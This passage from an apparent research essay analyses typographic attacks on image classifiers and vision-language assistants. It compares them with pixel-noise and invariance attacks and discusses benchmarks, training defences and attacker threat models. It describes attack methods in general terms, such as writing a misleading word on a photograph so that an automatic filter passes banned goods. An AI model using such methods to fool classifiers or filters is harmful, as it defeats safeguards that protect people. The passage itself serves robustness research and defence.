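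The first premise is also not specific to words. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) points out that a defence against small pixel changes does not protect a model against small rotations, so the premise would equally justify separate research on rotated pictures.

### Sensitivity, invariance and the labelled apple

A typographic attack is more like a sensitivity attack without the norm bound than an invariance attack. Putting an "iPod" label on an apple changes the model's answer, but the correct answer is still "apple". An invariance attack changes the correct answer while the model's answer stays the same, so typographic attacks do not fit the definition.

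However, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues explain in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that without a bound, the classification depends on the starting picture. Someone could also produce the picture of the labelled apple by photographing a real iPod next to a note with "iPod" on it, then replacing the device with an apple.

| Starting picture | Altered picture | True label | Model's answer |
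|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3 | the same 3 with faint computed noise | stays | changes |
| Handwritten 3 | 5 | changes | stays |
| Apple | apple labelled "iPod" | stays | changes |
| iPod labelled "iPod" | apple labelled "iPod" | changes | stays |

The third and fourth rows end with the same picture, but the third suggests that the model responds too much to the word, and the fourth that it responds too little to the object when the word is present. A defender could work on either fault. The CLIP defences that remove text features or switch off attention heads try to reduce the response to the word.

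Jacobsen and colleagues studied the second. They built an image classifier that can run backwards to turn its output back into a picture. Only part of the output determines the class probabilities. They combined that part from one picture with the rest from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the class probabilities of the first. The classifier was about as accurate on ImageNet as a ResNet-18, so a network can score well even when its classifications depend on little of what people see.

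In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) argues that the term "adversarial example" covers a series of model limitations, some of which may still be undiscovered. OpenAI reported typographic attacks two years later.

### Whether both attacks exploit shortcuts

Both attacks may have the same cause, contrary to the second premise, because a network learns whatever predicts the label, whether or not people would use it. In the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, this includes faint pixel patterns, and in web data it also includes words in an image that the caption repeats. Tramèr and colleagues extend the theory to invariance attacks. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and remains one when pixel values change by 0.4, although the amount of ink doesn't make a digit an 8.

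Jacobsen and colleagues tested something similar to a misleading label, using textures instead of words. They put MNIST digits on textured backgrounds, with a different type of texture for each digit during training, and then paired textures and digits at random for the test. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 87.8% of the test images. A network that looked only at the background would misclassify 90% by chance, so the ResNet had made almost no use of the digit's shape.

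Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which does not reward a network for using a second cue once the first is sufficient. Their alternative adds a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the unused part of the output, and trains the network to make that prediction impossible. This forces all the information about the label into the part that determines the answer. On their invertible network, the error rate on mismatched textures fell from 73.7% to 60.0%, which is an improvement but still a high error rate.

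The shortcut account persuasively explains how both weaknesses arise, but it doesn't distinguish them. Nor does the premise that the link between words and things is "often useful", because faint patterns are useful too. The weaknesses differ in what a developer would lose by removing them. Removing a model's response to words would leave it unable to read a road sign or a medicine label, while removing its use of faint patterns might cause more mistakes but wouldn't take away a skill that users ask for.

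It is also uncertain how far the learned association involves meaning. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) asked whether models encode what a word means or treat it mainly as a visual texture. Their dataset pairs words that look different but mean the same, and words that look alike but differ in meaning. They found that spelling and meaning compete in the early layers.

*QuISE* found that the content of attack text matters more than its appearance, but this doesn't show whether the effect comes from meaning or spelling, because changing the content also changed the letters. Lu and colleagues would have had to replace attack words with synonyms to separate the two. The link between "trash" and "waste container" is better evidence that meaning matters.

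### When a model should read

If a user shows an assistant the labelled apple, the right answer is "apple" when the user asks which fruit it is and "iPod" when the user asks what the note says. The picture is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the picture can't determine whether the model should use the text.

Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, built a test for this problem. Their opening example is a road scene with two questions, whether the car can proceed and what the speed limit is. A model that relies on all text correctly gives the limit as 20 km/h but wrongly stops the car, while one that ignores text correctly lets the car proceed but gives the limit as 60.

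The researchers built their test, RIO-Bench, from photographs in TextVQA, which come with questions about visible text. They added questions about objects, using another collection's object labels for the same photographs. They then added misleading text, which gives four versions of each scene.

| Question | Original picture | Picture with misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| About an object | recognise the object | ignore the added text |
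| About text | read the text | read the original text and ignore the added text |

In the bottom right case, the model has to use one piece of text and reject another, so reading all the text in the picture or ignoring all of it would not be enough. A language model wrote the misleading text for these questions, such as "Go" where the correct answer was "Stop". The researchers placed it away from the original text so that a person could still find the answer.

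Waseda and colleagues tested models including LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama 3.2 Vision. They report that recent models rely too much on misleading text when the question is about an object, and that defences that suppress text in general make models worse at reading.

Assistants already take some account of the question, since text unrelated to it affects them little, while text that offers a false answer misleads them much more. Lu and colleagues replaced the attack text in 1,810 picture-question pairs with words that were relevant or irrelevant to the question, and that did or did not match the picture. For a question about the colour of a cloth, for example, the name of a colour is relevant. When the words were relevant, two assistants were 10.3 and 11.7 points less accurate if the words did not match the picture than if they did. When the words were irrelevant, whether they matched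 the picture made little difference.

The third premise has two exceptions. A model should not ignore noise that changes the content of the picture. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of at most 16/255 that can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes. The model also needs to notice noise if a user asks whether a photograph is noisy. These exceptions hardly matter when each pixel value changes by only one or two steps.

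Some models, however, have only one task. A skin lesion classifier should always ignore writing, just as it should always ignore noise. The premise is therefore strongest for assistants that answer open questions and weak for single-purpose classifiers.

### Adversarial training over words

Even if the premises hold, the conclusion may not follow. Nothing in adversarial training requires the set of permitted changes to be a norm ball. A defender could use a set W of words, each with a font, size and position:

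min over θ: E over (x, y) of [max over w ∈ W of L(θ, x ⊕ w, y)]

Here x ⊕ w is the picture x with the text w written on it. The rest of the formula is unchanged, so one could argue that typographic robustness needs only a new set.

The first difficulty is finding the most damaging word. PGD can't search for it because the loss has no gradient from one word to the next, and trying 1,000 words in ten positions and five fonts would mean testing 50,000 versions of every picture. In practice, the defender has to train on a sample of them.

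Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) say in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that whether training on a sample of attacks is enough depends on who moves first. If the attacker's method does not depend on the defender's model, as when the attacker writes random class names on pictures, it produces a fixed distribution of pictures that the defender can sample and train on. But an attacker who tries out words on the finished model can look for the ones that training missed.

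The other difficulty is the label y, which the formula keeps fixed. An assistant also receives a question q, and the correct answer may depend on the added word:

min over θ: E over (x, q) of [max over w ∈ W of L(θ, x ⊕ w, q, y(x, w, q))]

For an image of an apple with a note attached, the correct answer to "Which fruit is this?" is "apple" whatever the note says, but the correct answer to "What does the note say?" changes with the word on it. Research on perturbations usually assumes that the attacker's change doesn't affect the correct answer, and that assumption fails for the second question.

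Waseda and colleagues handle this by fine-tuning a model on a balanced mixture of object questions and text questions about the same scenes, all with misleading text added. They use ordinary supervised fine-tuning and do not search for the worst word. They report that the model becomes robust to typographic attacks without losing its ability to read. Their method supports the objection in one respect, since it needs no new principle of training. But it required building a dataset in which the right answer changes with the question, and perturbing a labelled photograph within a norm ball does not produce one.

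CLIP would need a further change, because its image encoder computes the embedding without access to the question. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that receives an instruction along with the picture. The researchers wrote the name of one ImageNet class on a picture of another, and the instruction determined whether the embedding represented the object or the text. Instructing the encoder to ignore the text made it more robust to typographic attacks. This ability is useful only because the right response to text varies.

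### Attackers without a norm bound

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. Gilmer and colleagues argue that most work on defending against perturbations assumes an attacker unlike any seen in practice. They propose five sets of rules for attackers and look for real cases of each.

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given picture with changes nobody can detect | none found |
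| Content-preserving perturbation | a given picture, changed in any way that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks genuine | a disguise that gets past both guards and face recognition |
| Content-constrained input | anything that carries the required content | spam that still contains its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

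"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) reports finding no compelling case in which an attacker needs the change to be undetectable. Being hard to notice often helps, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one. The label on the apple is what the paper calls a content-preserving perturbation, and a false price tag could count as a non-suspicious input. Typographic attacks therefore fit the paper's attack scenarios better than faint noise does.

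Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether an attacker could reach the same goal more easily. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes less skill than computing a perturbation. The same concern applies to some typographic attacks, since a person close enough to stick a word on a road sign could also remove the sign. Adding words makes more sense when people still have to recognise the object. For example, a seller of banned goods might add a harmless word to a photograph so that an automatic filter passes it but buyers can still see what is for sale.

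General research on attacks without a norm bound might already cover the learned link between words and things. Brown and colleagues, for example, proposed a contest in which models have to tell birds from bicycles under such attacks.

1. Defenders publish a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. It must get at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures right, so it cannot abstain every time.
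2. Attackers receive the model's weights and code and may submit any picture.
3. At least three people check each picture. It counts only if all of them are certain that it shows one of the two and not the other.
4. A single confident mistake defeats the model. The first to survive for 90 days wins the main prize.

A clear photograph of a bird beside the word "bicycle" would probably be a valid entry, because the rules exclude drawings and models of the other object but do not mention its name. A threat definition broad enough to include typographic attacks therefore existed before anyone had discovered them. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) later extended unrestricted attacks to ImageNet.

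But the only question in the bird-or-bicycle contest is which of the two objects a picture shows, so a model that could not read at all would lose nothing. A formal definition by Liu and colleagues, in their study of random directions, has a similar gap. It requires a defended model to have a low loss on both clean pictures and pictures with misleading text, but the correct answer is always the object, so a model could meet both requirements after losing all its ability to read. RIO-Bench fills this gap by including questions about the text as well.

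### Cases between words and noise

Dividing research into "words" and "noise" would leave several attacks without an obvious place. The table applies the three premises to some of them.

| Change to the picture | Outside the usual norm bound | People recognise what it stands for | Right response depends on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint PGD noise | no | no | hardly ever |
| M-Attack's perturbation | no | partly, when magnified | hardly ever |
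| Adversarial patch | yes | seldom | seldom |
| Wrong word on a note | yes | yes | yes |
| Road sign printed on a shirt | yes | yes | yes |

Neither a norm bound nor the presence of meaning separates typographic attacks from all other attacks. An adversarial patch is as visible as a word, although a model can nearly always ignore the patch. M-Attack's perturbations stay within a norm bound, but they contain shapes from another picture.

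The shirt example comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who mention that self-driving cars have to cope with pedestrians wearing road signs. The car should not obey the sign, but an assistant should be able to describe the shirt. The same is true if the sign has only a picture and no words. So the reason for separate research also applies to anything else that represents an object without being that object, including posters, toys and logos. Written words are the easiest of these to produce and test, but a field limited to them would be too narrow.

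The need for special fixes is the least certain part of the conclusion, because some larger assistants resist misleading text without any dedicated defence, at least when the words were not chosen for their effect on the model. Newer assistants may resist words chosen that way too. That progress would not help CLIP-style models used without a language model, as in image search. Better general training might eventually make dedicated fixes unnecessary for assistants, but only tests with questions about both the object and the text could confirm this.
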